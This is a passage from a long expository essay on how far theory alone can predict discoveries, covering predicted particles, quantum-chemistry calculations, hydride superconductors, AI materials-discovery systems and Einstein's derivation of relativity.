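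Barnes, Connolly and colleagues took about 100,000 photographs of particle tracks in liquid hydrogen for *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three* (1964). One showed a particle with the right charge and strangeness and a mass of 1,686 ± 12 MeV, which they identified as the missing "omega-minus". As with Neptune, earlier observers had probably recorded it without recognising it. According to the Particle Data Group's *Ω− Mass*, in 1973 a physicist identified two events from 1955 as omega-minuses.

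### Particles that equations seemed to require

Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. It explained the electron's spin and magnetism, which experimenters had already inferred from the light that atoms emit. But it also allowed states of negative energy, and ordinary electrons should have fallen into them. Dirac proposed that other electrons already filled nearly all of these states. An unfilled state, or "hole", would behave like a particle with positive charge, much as an empty space in a full car park seems to move backwards when cars move forwards into it.

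He first thought that the holes were protons, since physicists knew of no other positive particle. But a hole must have the same mass as an electron, and a proton is about 1,800 times heavier. If protons were holes, they would also destroy electrons on contact, so ordinary atoms could not last. Dirac (1931) gave up the idea in *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field* and proposed "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", which he called the anti-electron. He did not expect anyone to find it in nature because it would quickly meet an electron and vanish. Two colliding gamma rays could create one, but he considered the available beams far too weak.

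Carl Anderson found the particle the following year in cosmic rays, which arrive from space. He photographed their tracks in a chamber inside a strong magnet, which bends positive and negative particles in opposite directions. Some tracks could have come from either a light positive particle moving down or an ordinary electron moving up. He put a lead plate across the chamber to tell the two apart, since a particle loses energy in the lead and bends more sharply afterwards. One track showed a light positive particle moving upwards through the plate.

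Anderson, in *Unraveling the Particle Content of Cosmic Rays*, calls his discovery of the positron "wholly accidental" and says that Dirac's theory, which he knew about, "played no part whatsoever". There is no reason to doubt him, since Millikan had asked him to build the chamber to measure the energies of cosmic-ray electrons. Leone and Robotti (2012), in *An uninvited guest*, add that two other teams had observed positrons a few months earlier. Dirac's theory did help physicists understand what Anderson had found. By the end of 1933 they had identified his positron with Dirac's anti-electron, according to *Positron, Discovery of*.

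The main subject of Dirac's 1931 paper was another, less successful idea. Every known magnet has a north and a south pole, but he showed that quantum mechanics allows a pole to exist alone if its strength is a multiple of a fixed amount. A single such pole anywhere would explain why electric charge comes in whole-number multiples of a basic unit, but nobody has found one. His mathematics permitted isolated poles but did not require them, whereas holes followed from an equation that already described electrons correctly.

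The prediction of the neutrino began with a mismatch like the one in Uranus's orbit. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else came out, electrons from the same kind of nucleus should all carry the same energy, but experiments from 1914 onwards found a wide spread. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the total heat from a radioactive sample and found that the missing energy had not stayed in it. Niels Bohr was prepared to believe that energy was not always conserved, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen, neutral particle carried the rest away.

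Pauli was right, but it took 26 years to detect the particle, because a neutrino can usually pass straight through the Earth. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines set up tanks beside a nuclear reactor, which emits enormous numbers of neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos). Very occasionally one hits a proton and produces a positron and a neutron, which give two flashes of light a few millionths of a second apart. Cowan and Reines reported these paired flashes in 1956. Physicists knew from theory to look for this signal, but they could not have confirmed that the particle exists by calculation alone.

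Physicists knew from radioactive decay that the weak force acts only over tiny distances, which suggested that the particles carrying it were heavy. But the most promising equations required these particles to have no mass. In 1964 several physicists, including Peter Higgs, showed that a field filling all of space could give them mass without spoiling the equations. The field would also have its own particle, now called the Higgs boson.

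The theory did not fix the Higgs boson's mass, but for any given mass, physicists could calculate how often collisions should produce the particle and what it should decay into. Experimenters could therefore search one range of masses after another. They also had a strong reason to expect success at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, because without the Higgs boson or something that did the same job, the equations gave probabilities greater than one for certain collisions within the LHC's reach. In 2012, two teams there announced that they had found a particle with a mass of about 125 GeV, or 125,000 MeV.

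### Decays and partners that nobody has found

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory called SU(5), in which three of the fundamental forces are aspects of a single one. It drew on the measured strengths of those forces and the charges of the known particles, and explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's. It also implied that protons eventually decay, for example into a positron and a neutral pion.

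Physicists calculated the proton's predicted lifetime from the energy at which the three forces would become equally strong. The lifetime depends on the fourth power of that energy, so a small error in the energy causes a much larger error in the lifetime. For the simplest version of SU(5), estimates came to no more than about 10³² years. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, so experimenters have to watch a very large number of protons instead of waiting for one to decay.

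The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan is a huge tank of water fitted with sensors that would pick up the flash from a decaying proton. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) used up to 27,200 tonnes of that water, which contains about 9 × 10³³ protons. If the proton's lifetime were 10³² years, roughly 90 of them would decay each year. The team found no signal in 22 years of data and concluded that the lifetime for p → e+π0 is more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. That rules out the simplest SU(5) theory by a wide margin. More complicated theories allow longer lifetimes, and physicists have continued to search for other decays, as in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026).

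Supersymmetry predicts a heavier partner for every known particle. Its supporters had several reasons for proposing it, but none was an observation that conflicted with accepted theory. Their main reason was that quantum effects ought to make the Higgs boson enormously heavy unless something cancels them almost perfectly. The partners would cancel these effects naturally, but only if they were not too heavy themselves, so many physicists expected the LHC to find them. It has found none, and in simple models, searches have ruled out gluinos, the partners of gluons, with masses up to about 2,000 GeV.

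This failure is less decisive than SU(5)'s, because heavier partners could still exist. Supersymmetry did fairly well on another prediction, the mass of the Higgs boson. *Higgs-mass predictions in the MSSM and beyond* (Slavich, Heinemeyer and colleagues, 2020) explains that supersymmetric models allow physicists to calculate this mass, which the Standard Model leaves open. The simplest models put it below about 135 GeV, and it was measured at about 125 GeV. But the partners have to be rather heavy to raise the mass that far, which weakens the original reason for expecting them.

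### How often the reasoning works

| Case | Data that went in | Prediction | Outcome | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Positions of Uranus since 1690 | Planet at 325°58′ | Found less than 1° away | Under 1 (1846) |
| Vulcan | Movement of Mercury's perihelion | Planet or belt inside Mercury's orbit | Never found; the law was wrong | 56 (1859–1915) |
| Gallium, scandium, germanium | Weights and chemistry of known elements | Weights of 68, 44 and 72 | Weights of 69.7, 45.0 and 72.6 | 4, 8 and 15 |
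| Mendeleev's five elements after barium | Same | Relatives of iodine, caesium and others | No such elements in those places | None found since 1871 |
| Positron | Light from atoms; stability of matter | Positive particle with the electron's mass | Found by accident | 1 (1931–1932) |
| Isolated magnetic pole | Charge comes in fixed units | Allowed, with a fixed minimum strength | None found | None found since 1931 |
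| Neutrino | Energies in beta decay | Light neutral particle | Found | 26 (1930–1956) |
| Omega-minus | Nine known particles | About 1,680 MeV | 1,686 ± 12 MeV | 2 (1962–1964) |
| Higgs boson | Short range of the weak force | Particle of unknown mass | Found at about 125 GeV | 48 (1964–2012) |
| Proton decay in simplest SU(5) | Strengths of three forces | Lifetime of up to about 10³² years | More than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years | None found since 1974 |
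| Superpartners | Known particles and forces | Partners within the LHC's reach | None found | None found since about 1980 |

Nobody can use famous cases like these to estimate how often such predictions succeed, because the history of science has a strong survivorship bias. Textbooks cover Neptune but leave out most of the predicted objects that nobody found. Vulcan is an exception, largely because Urbain Le Verrier had predicted both it and Neptune, and because the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Vulcan was meant to explain became evidence for general relativity.

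A fair count would start with predictions listed before the answer was known. *Higgs-mass predictions* (Schücker, 2007) comes close. It collects published predictions of the Higgs boson's mass, and Schücker kept adding to it until at least 2011, a year before the discovery. Its more than seventy entries range from 109 GeV to over 200 GeV, and more than two dozen include the measured mass, 125 GeV, within their stated errors.

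One prediction of the Higgs boson's mass gave a range from 72 to 322 GeV, which was almost certain to include the true value. Another group predicted 275 ± 25 GeV in the first version of its paper and 124 ± 10 GeV in the sixth. The successful predictions also rest on incompatible ideas. Some treat the Higgs boson as a pair of top quarks bound together, and others rely on a fifth dimension or a particular theory of quantum gravity. At least eight also predicted superpartners, which nobody has found. With so many guesses spread over a fairly narrow range, some were bound to be right, so a correct mass is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

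Even this list is incomplete, because Schücker left out predictions that experiments had already refuted. A proper count would include them, and would need rules for how precise a prediction has to be and whether Mendeleev's five failures count as five or one. Unresolved predictions are also hard to classify. In 1950 the neutrino had gone undetected for twenty years, and anyone counting then might have counted it as a failure.

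Finally, the count should separate predictions by how well experimenters had tested the law behind them. Pauli's prediction relied on the conservation of energy, while supersymmetry relies on a symmetry that nobody has observed. It is reasonable to trust predictions like Pauli's more, but Newton's law was among the best-tested in science when Le Verrier used it to explain Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet that does not exist.

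## Calculating the properties of molecules and materials

In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws behind the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. Those laws are quantum mechanics, and they have passed every test chemists have given them. In a first-principles calculation, chemists use these equations to work out a molecule's properties without any measurements of the molecule itself.

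### From the equation to the molecule

The main equation is Schrödinger's, HΨ = EΨ. H adds up the energy of the particles' motion, the attraction between electrons and nuclei, and the repulsion between particles of the same charge. Ψ, the wave function, gives the probability of finding the particles in any arrangement, and E is the total energy. The chemist only has to supply the nuclei, the number of electrons and a few constants of nature, such as the electron's mass. Water, for example, has one oxygen nucleus, two hydrogen nuclei and ten electrons.

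Almost every calculation begins with the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron, so chemists treat the nuclei as fixed and solve the equation for the electrons alone. Repeating this for many positions of the nuclei gives an energy for each possible shape of the molecule. The molecule settles into the shape with the lowest energy. How steeply the energy rises around that minimum gives the molecule's vibrational frequencies, and the energy needed to pull the atoms apart gives the strength of the bonds.

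A hydrogen molecule has only two electrons, so the calculation can be almost exact. *Nonadiabatic corrections to the wave function and energy* (2007) shows how the energy needed to split the molecule builds up, in cm⁻¹, a unit of energy that spectroscopists use:

| What the calculation includes | Energy to split H₂ (cm⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| Electrons only, with the nuclei held still | 36,112.593 |
| Main effect of the nuclei's motion | 36,118.364 |
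| Remaining effects of the nuclei's motion | 36,118.810 |
| Relativity | 36,118.292 |
| Quantum theory of light and charge | 36,118.054 |
| Measured value | 36,118.062 ± 0.010 |

The first line alone is accurate to within 0.02%. The other lines matter only for very precise answers, but that precision let theorists catch a mistake in an experiment.

### Two measurements that calculation corrected

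In 1960 Gerhard Herzberg and Monfils measured the energy needed to split H₂ as 36,113.0 ± 0.3 cm⁻¹, which seemed to agree perfectly with theory. *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen* (Doran, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes how this agreement ended when Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz included smaller effects, such as relativity, in their calculation and got 36,117.4 cm⁻¹. The difference is only about one part in 8,000, but it was about fifteen times the measurement's stated error.

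There was good reason to side with the theorists because, apart from some small corrections, their method can only make the molecule's energy too high and so make the bond look too weak. Their calculated bond strength was higher than the measured one, which an error of this kind could not explain. The discrepancy led Herzberg to measure the spectrum again with a much larger spectrograph, and by 1970 his new value agreed with the calculation.

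Theory and experiment can also agree by luck. They matched very closely again in 2009, but *Benchmarking theory with an improved measurement of the ionization and dissociation energies* (2019) reports that the match was accidental, because the theorists had underestimated one of the corrections. They have since fixed the error, and *Nonadiabatic QED correction to the dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule* (2018) gives a dissociation energy of 36,118.069632 cm⁻¹. Doran and colleagues measure 36,118.0696646 cm⁻¹, which differs by about one part in a billion. The measurement is now more than five times as precise as the best calculation. For one excited state of helium, which also has two electrons, theory and experiment still disagree by nine times the expected error, and nobody knows which is wrong.

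Methylene (CH₂) has eight electrons and is so reactive that it hardly survives long enough to study. Herzberg had recorded its spectrum too, and concluded that its three atoms lie in a straight or very nearly straight line. A 1960 calculation predicted that the molecule was bent, with an angle of about 129°, but most chemists believed Herzberg. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer did a larger calculation and got 135°. Magnetic measurements soon showed that the molecule was bent, and Herzberg reinterpreted his spectrum accordingly. Sherrill (1998) lists an angle of 133.93° based on experiment and a calculated angle of 133.82°.

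Methylene caused another dispute a few years later. Two of its electrons can spin in parallel or in opposite directions, and experimenters tried to measure the energy difference between these two states. They used a laser to knock an electron off a CH₂⁻ ion and measured how fast it left. This gave 19.5 kilocalories per mole, about twice what theorists expected. Harding and Goddard, in *Methylene*, calculated the whole spectrum and showed that the lowest three bands came from ions that were already vibrating. The vibrations had given the electrons extra energy and made the difference look too large. Measurements in the 1980s put the difference at about 9 kilocalories per mole.

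Harding and Goddard found the mistake without a new experiment. A superintelligence could presumably find many more like it in the published spectra of thousands of small molecules.

### The cost of extra electrons

The method that works for hydrogen quickly becomes impossible for larger molecules. Electrons repel one another, so the position of each depends on all the rest, and the calculation has to consider arrangements of all the electrons together instead of treating each one separately.

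Electrons occupy orbitals, each of which can hold one electron of each spin. Suppose there are 20 orbitals and 20 electrons, ten of each spin. There are 184,756 ways to place the ten electrons of each spin, and any choice for one spin can go with any choice for the other, so there are 184,756², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁰, arrangements in total. An exact wave function needs a number for each arrangement. Storing these numbers takes about 270 gigabytes, which a large computer can manage.

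Forty electrons can be arranged in 40 orbitals in about 1.9 × 10²² ways, and storing one number for each arrangement would take roughly 150 billion terabytes. A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons. Even a calculation that included every arrangement would be exact only for the chosen orbitals, and an accurate answer usually needs many more orbitals than electrons.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The simplest, Hartree–Fock, lets each electron respond only to the average position of the others. Coupled-cluster methods start from there and add corrections for how small groups of electrons avoid one another. The most popular version is very accurate for ordinary molecules, but its running time grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long.

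For crystals and large molecules, most researchers use density functional theory, which replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density is much simpler because it depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula that connects the two. Researchers use approximate formulas instead. They have adjusted some of these to fit measurements of other substances, so calculations that use them are not strictly from first principles.

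These methods work best when one arrangement of the electrons is much more important than the rest. They can fail badly when many arrangements matter about equally, as often happens when bonds are breaking or when a material contains metals such as iron or copper. For example, the standard density formulas of the 1980s implied that the copper oxide La₂CuO₄ conducts electricity like a metal, but it is an insulator.

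A quantum computer could avoid the storage problem because it obeys the same laws as the electrons. It could represent 40 electrons in 40 orbitals with 80 quantum bits (qubits), two for each orbital. But qubits make errors, and correcting them takes many extra qubits. In 2021 researchers estimated that a calculation on the iron and molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia would need about four million qubits. The computer must also start from a state close to the one of interest, which can be hard to find. In 2023 Garnet Chan's group at Caltech and its collaborators concluded that there was not yet evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage across chemistry, partly because approximations run on ordinary computers often do well. Quantum computers may be most useful for the minority of materials on which those approximations fail.

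### Superconductors, predicted and stumbled upon

Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the first one in 1911, when he cooled mercury to a few degrees above absolute zero (Lee, 2026, *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?*). Physicists had the right equations once they developed quantum mechanics in the 1920s, but they took about thirty more years, until 1957, to work out how those equations produce superconductivity.

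John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity with what is now called BCS theory. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the nearby nuclei slightly towards it, and the extra positive charge there attracts a second electron. The two electrons form a pair, and pairs can move without resistance if the material is cold enough. Light atoms help because they vibrate quickly, so in 1968 Neil Ashcroft suggested that hydrogen would be an excellent superconductor if somebody could squeeze it into a metal.

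That has proved extremely hard. In 1935 Eugene Wigner and Hillard Huntington estimated that hydrogen would become a metal at about 25 gigapascals (GPa) or somewhat more. One GPa is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. *Unusual sulfur isotope effect and extremely high critical temperature in H3S superconductor* gives a figure of about 500 GPa, twenty times as high. Wigner and Huntington used the right equation, but they had to approximate it crudely and guess how hydrogen molecules would respond to pressure. Ashcroft later proposed using hydrogen-rich compounds, which should become metals at lower pressures.

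Theorists have since predicted several such superconductors before anyone made them:

| Compound | Calculated superconducting temperature | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| CaH₆ | 220–235 K at 150 GPa (2012) | 210 K at 160 GPa (2022) |
| H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa (2014) | 203 K at 155 GPa (2015) |
| LaH₁₀ | 274–286 K at 210 GPa (2017) | 250–260 K at 180–190 GPa (2019) |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ | Up to 331 K at 250 GPa (2024) | 271–298 K at 195–266 GPa (2025 preprint) |

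The history of H₃S is more complicated than the table shows. According to *Clathrate metal superhydrides under high-pressure conditions*, researchers had ignored hydrogen sulfide (H₂S) because they believed that pressure would split it into hydrogen and sulfur. A 2014 calculation predicted that it would not, and that H₂S would superconduct at up to 80 K. Drozdov, Eremets and colleagues tested this by compressing H₂S (*Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures*, 2015). The samples they kept cold behaved roughly as predicted, but when they let compressed samples warm up, the superconducting temperature rose to 203 K (−70 °C).

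The experimenters didn't know which compound they had made. Another group had already calculated that H₃S would superconduct at 191 to 204 K, and *Mechanism for the Structural Transformation to the Modulated Superconducting Phase* explains that Drozdov and colleagues proposed H₃S because this range matched the temperature they had measured. X-ray measurements later supported their proposal. The H₂S had decomposed into H₃S and sulfur rather than hydrogen and sulfur. The H₃S calculation was a real prediction because it came first, but the experimenters found the compound while testing H₂S.

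Earlier calculations had been less successful. Before 2015, theorists had predicted superconducting temperatures of 50 to 235 K for many hydrogen compounds, but Drozdov and colleagues note that the highest anyone had measured in one was 17 K.

The newest claim is for a room-temperature superconductor. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Predicted hot superconductivity in LaSc2H24 under pressure*, searched for stable combinations of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen and found one in which cages of hydrogen atoms surround the two metals. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, report making it. The resistance of their best sample began to drop sharply at 298 K (25 °C), and the resistance of two samples fell to zero. A magnetic field lowered the temperature of the drop, as expected for a superconductor.

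They compare this with a predicted 296 K, which allows for the irregular way hydrogen atoms vibrate. The agreement is less close if one uses He and colleagues' headline figure of 331 K. X-rays showed the lanthanum and scandium in the predicted places but couldn't locate the hydrogen atoms. In *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* (Dumé, 2025), Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol says that the measurements strongly suggest superconductivity, but that the X-ray evidence leaves some doubt about which compound is responsible. The team had also not yet directly shown that the material expels magnetic fields, the other classic sign of a superconductor.

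*Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026) offers an explanation of why scandium raises the superconducting temperature, but as another calculation it can't establish what was in the sample. Two of the scientists who predicted the compound, Hanyu Liu and Yanming Ma, also helped to make it, so replication by an independent laboratory would be more convincing than further runs by the original one.

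Claims of superconductivity in hydrides call for caution. Conover and Riordon report that *Nature* retracted a paper by Ranga Dias claiming room-temperature superconductivity in 2023, after eight of his ten co-authors said that it misrepresented the materials and measurements. *Absence of magnetic evidence for superconductivity in hydrides under high pressure* (2021) disputes the evidence for these compounds more generally. Song and colleagues note that newer techniques can detect the expulsion of magnetic fields even in samples squeezed between diamonds, though their own samples, 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across, gave too weak a signal.

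Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, by contrast, discovered the first copper-oxide superconductor by experiment in 1986, and no theory had led them to expect it. Other experimenters soon found related compounds that superconduct at up to 133 K without added pressure. *The Lattice* reports that physicists at the University of Houston raised this record to 151 K in March 2026 by squeezing a copper oxide known since 1993 and then releasing the pressure. Theorists still don't agree on why copper oxides superconduct.

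Schrödinger's equation applies to both the hydrogen-compound and copper-oxide superconductors. The usual approximations work well for the hydrogen compounds, and theorists can use BCS theory to work out what to look for. In the copper oxides, the electrons repel one another so strongly that the approximations are unreliable, and theorists can't calculate enough to tell which of their explanations is right. A superintelligence would start with the same equation and a great many published measurements. Its best chance of progress would be to find a better approximation, and the problem seems a fair test of how far reasoning could get without new experiments.

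### Whether there is always a shortcut

Better approximations have already saved a lot of calculation. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied Schrödinger's equation to H₂ and got about half of the energy needed to split it. By 1935 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had come within 0.05% of the modern value, before electronic computers existed. They succeeded mainly by choosing a form for the wave function that better described how the two electrons avoid each other.

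The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks that such shortcuts must eventually run out. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. His favourite example is rule 30, which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. This simple rule produces an apparently random pattern, and nobody has found a formula that predicts the colours many steps ahead without computing the steps in between. He concludes that AI will never solve all of science.

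Wolfram bases this on his "Principle of Computational Equivalence", which is roughly the conjecture that most systems with complicated behaviour perform computations as sophisticated as any a scientist or an AI could use to predict them. He also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a similar pattern of cells. It predicted the simple parts well but got the complicated parts only roughly right. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since the network was small and Wolfram says he wouldn't be surprised if later methods did much better.

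In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can always determine whether a material has a "spectral gap", a minimum amount of energy needed to excite it. Even a superintelligence could not find such a method. But the proof concerns infinitely large, artificial materials, and it doesn't rule out finding the answer for any particular real one.

Even if Wolfram is right, his claim applies only to predicting everything a system does, and a chemist who wants to know a liquid's boiling point doesn't need the path of every molecule. Wolfram agrees that there are always "pockets" in which shortcuts exist, and says that science mostly takes place there. Even without a shortcut, a computer can often work through the steps of a process faster than nature does. Chaos, in which tiny errors in the starting point grow, is a separate problem. Strongly interacting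 electrons are hard to simulate because an ordinary computer needs vastly more steps than the electrons themselves seem to take. A clever method might reduce that number for copper oxides, and Wolfram's argument doesn't rule this out.

### Predicting a material and making it

AI systems have made one part of this work, predicting which crystals are stable, much faster. Chemists call a crystal stable if no mixture of other substances containing the same atoms has less energy. If such a mixture does have less energy, the crystal will tend to break down into it, at least at very low temperatures.

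In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a neural network that estimates the energy of a proposed crystal. The system generated candidates by altering known crystals, checked the promising ones with density functional theory, and used the results to train the network further. It found 2.2 million crystals that appeared stable compared with known materials. About 380,000 of them still appeared stable when also compared with the other new candidates. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

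Those 736 show that the predictions weren't arbitrary, but they are weak evidence about the rest. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained scarce radioactive elements. GNoME was also trained on density functional theory calculations, so it probably shares that method's errors, which searching more crystals doesn't correct.

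A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to make predicted materials in the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. If a recipe fails, software suggests another. The team reported in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the 41 as new.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They found problems in the automatic X-ray analysis, but their most interesting objection was to the predictions, which gave each kind of atom its own place in the crystal. In many real materials, two metals share the same places at random, and the two arrangements are often hard to tell apart with X-rays. The critics thought that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were known, disordered materials that the team had mistaken for new, ordered ones. The A-Lab's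 leaders replied that a person could have done the analysis more carefully, but that the laboratory had shown that robots could plan and carry out syntheses. Both sides may be right, since making a known material automatically is still useful.

A similar argument followed Microsoft's MatterGen in 2025. The system takes a desired property and proposes crystals that should have it. Researchers made one of them, TaCr₂O₆, and its measured stiffness was within about 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the product was a disordered compound first reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

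More encouraging reports have appeared since. ECOticias' *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026) says that AI helped scientists discover two new superconductors, whose atoms form a "kagome" pattern like a woven basket. *The Lattice* describes a consortium that is screening materials by calculation and hopes to discover a room-temperature superconductor by 2033. But screening can only produce candidates, and somebody still has to work out how to make them.

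A stable material may be hard to make because its atoms can get stuck on the way from one arrangement to another. For example, graphite has slightly less energy than diamond at ordinary pressure, but diamonds turn into graphite too slowly to notice. Drozdov and colleagues had to cool H₂S to about 200 K before compressing it. When they loaded it at room temperature, they found only sulfur. They also saw no superconductivity in samples that they loaded cold but warmed before the pressure reached about 100 GPa.

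LaSc₂H₂₄ was even harder to make. Calculations by He and colleagues had predicted that it would be stable at 167 GPa, but Song and colleagues failed to make it below 200 GPa, and about ten more attempts between 200 and 250 GPa also failed. It formed at around 260 GPa. Lanthanum and scandium don't mix well when melted together, so the team spent about a year finding another way to prepare them in the right proportions. Dumé reports that most of the experiments failed and that the team damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds.

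In principle, a recipe for making a material also follows from known laws, and a simulation could find it by tracking the atoms as they react. But the atoms vibrate so quickly that the simulation usually has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Simulating an hour in a furnace would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps. Researchers can skip most of these if they already know which reaction to study, but for a new material they often don't. A superintelligence could look for patterns in old recipes instead. It would have plenty of successes to learn from but few failures, because chemists seldom publish them.

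## Building a new law from conflicts between old ones

When two laws of physics contradict each other, physicists can look for a new law that removes the contradiction. Albert Einstein did this twice, with special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. He ran no experiments of his own for either theory, so they are the strongest case for finding new laws by theory alone.

### Light and the addition of speeds

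A passenger who walks forwards at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h passes the trees outside at 105 km/h. Physicists had added speeds this way since Galileo. But in the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found equations for electricity and magnetism that allow waves to travel at about 300,000 km/s, the speed of light. He concluded that light is such a wave. The equations include no reference point for this speed, and by Galileo's rule it can't be the same relative to the passenger and relative to the trees.

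Most physicists assumed that light moved at this speed only relative to the ether, its supposed medium. The Earth travels round the Sun at 30 km/s, so they expected light to seem slightly faster in some directions than in others. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared two perpendicular beams and found less than a twentieth of the expected difference.

Einstein kept Maxwell's equations and gave up Galileo's rule. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that everyone measures the same speed of light, c. From these two postulates he derived how the time t of an event at position x appears to someone moving at speed v:

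t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

If two events have the same t but different x, they have different values of t′. Observers in relative motion therefore disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. Speeds u and v now combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). For the walker on the train this is still 105 km/h to within a trillionth, but if u is the speed of light, the combined speed is c at any train speed.

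Others had most of this mathematics already. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, notes that Henri Poincaré treated t′ as "fictitious time", whereas Einstein took it to be time itself. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and got the same predictions as Einstein, so no experiment could tell their theories apart. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's because it didn't need an undetectable medium, which is a reasonable preference but not a deduction.

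### From falling bodies to curved spacetime

Special relativity removed one contradiction but exposed another, with Newton's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly, so if the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once, about eight minutes before anyone on it saw the Sun go out. But in special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which events are simultaneous, so "at once" has no definite meaning.

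In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review of relativity. Einstein could fit electromagnetism and mechanics into the new theory, but gravity was harder. He then had what he later called his happiest thought, that a person falling from a roof does not feel their own weight. Anything they let go of falls beside them, as if there were no gravity.

All bodies fall at the same rate because their gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls them, equals their inertial mass, which determines how hard they are to accelerate. Newton's theory treats this equality as a coincidence. Einstein built on this equality by proposing the equivalence principle, which states that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A beam of light crossing an accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to the lift, so gravity should bend light too. By similar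 reasoning, clocks should run slower where gravity is stronger.

Einstein next needed a way to describe gravity mathematically, and he found a clue in a spinning disc. According to special relativity, a ruler lying along the rim shrinks in its direction of motion, while a ruler pointing towards the centre does not. More rulers therefore fit around the rim than Euclid's geometry allows. If acceleration can change geometry, then by the equivalence principle gravity can as well.

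From 1912 Einstein worked with a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, who knew the geometry of curved spaces. They described gravity with the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point that gives the separation between neighbouring events. They looked for equations that would determine the metric from the matter and energy present. These equations had to include gravity's own energy as a source of gravity and reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak.

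Grossmann found the right mathematical object, the Riemann curvature tensor, and got very close to the final equations. But he and Einstein rejected the equations he had reached because they did not seem to reproduce Newton's law. The two had wrongly assumed that a weak, unchanging gravitational field would leave space flat and affect only time. In the final theory, such a field also curves space, but planets move too slowly for this to make much difference, so Newton's law remains a good approximation.

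In 1913 they published a different theory, known as the *Entwurf* ("draft"), with ten complicated equations that had no clear geometrical meaning. According to Zahavy, the theory had failed by the summer and autumn of 1915. It gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not handle rotation, and Einstein's proof that its equations were the only possible ones was flawed.

He went back to the requirement that the equations should keep the same form in any coordinates. In November 1915, knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, he sent the Prussian Academy a paper every week for four weeks. The last, dated 25 November, contained the finished equations:

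Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and T on the right describes the matter and energy in it. The constant κ follows from the known strength of gravity, so Einstein had no number left to adjust.

A better reasoner could have saved Einstein about two years. His false assumption about weak fields was an error in derivation, so finding it required no new measurement.

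### Mercury and starlight

Einstein announced the result for Mercury on 18 November, a week before he had the final equations. His equations had already reached their final form for empty space, so the result still held. A planet's perihelion moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

Here GM, the strength of the Sun's gravity, is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s². Mercury's average distance from the Sun, a, is 5.791 × 10¹⁰ m, and e = 0.2056 measures how stretched its orbit is. The top of the fraction is then 2.50 × 10²¹ and the bottom is 4.98 × 10²⁷, which gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury goes round the Sun 415.2 times a century, so the total is 43.0 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier, who blamed Vulcan for the unexplained movement, had put it at about 38 arcseconds, and Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to about 43.

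This was a postdiction, but a very good one because, as Science 2.0 points out, Einstein obtained the number without adjusting anything to make it fit. He also predicted that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 4GM/(Rc²), where R is the Sun's radius. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds, twice what he had expected before 1915, because his earlier calculations had left out the curvature of space.

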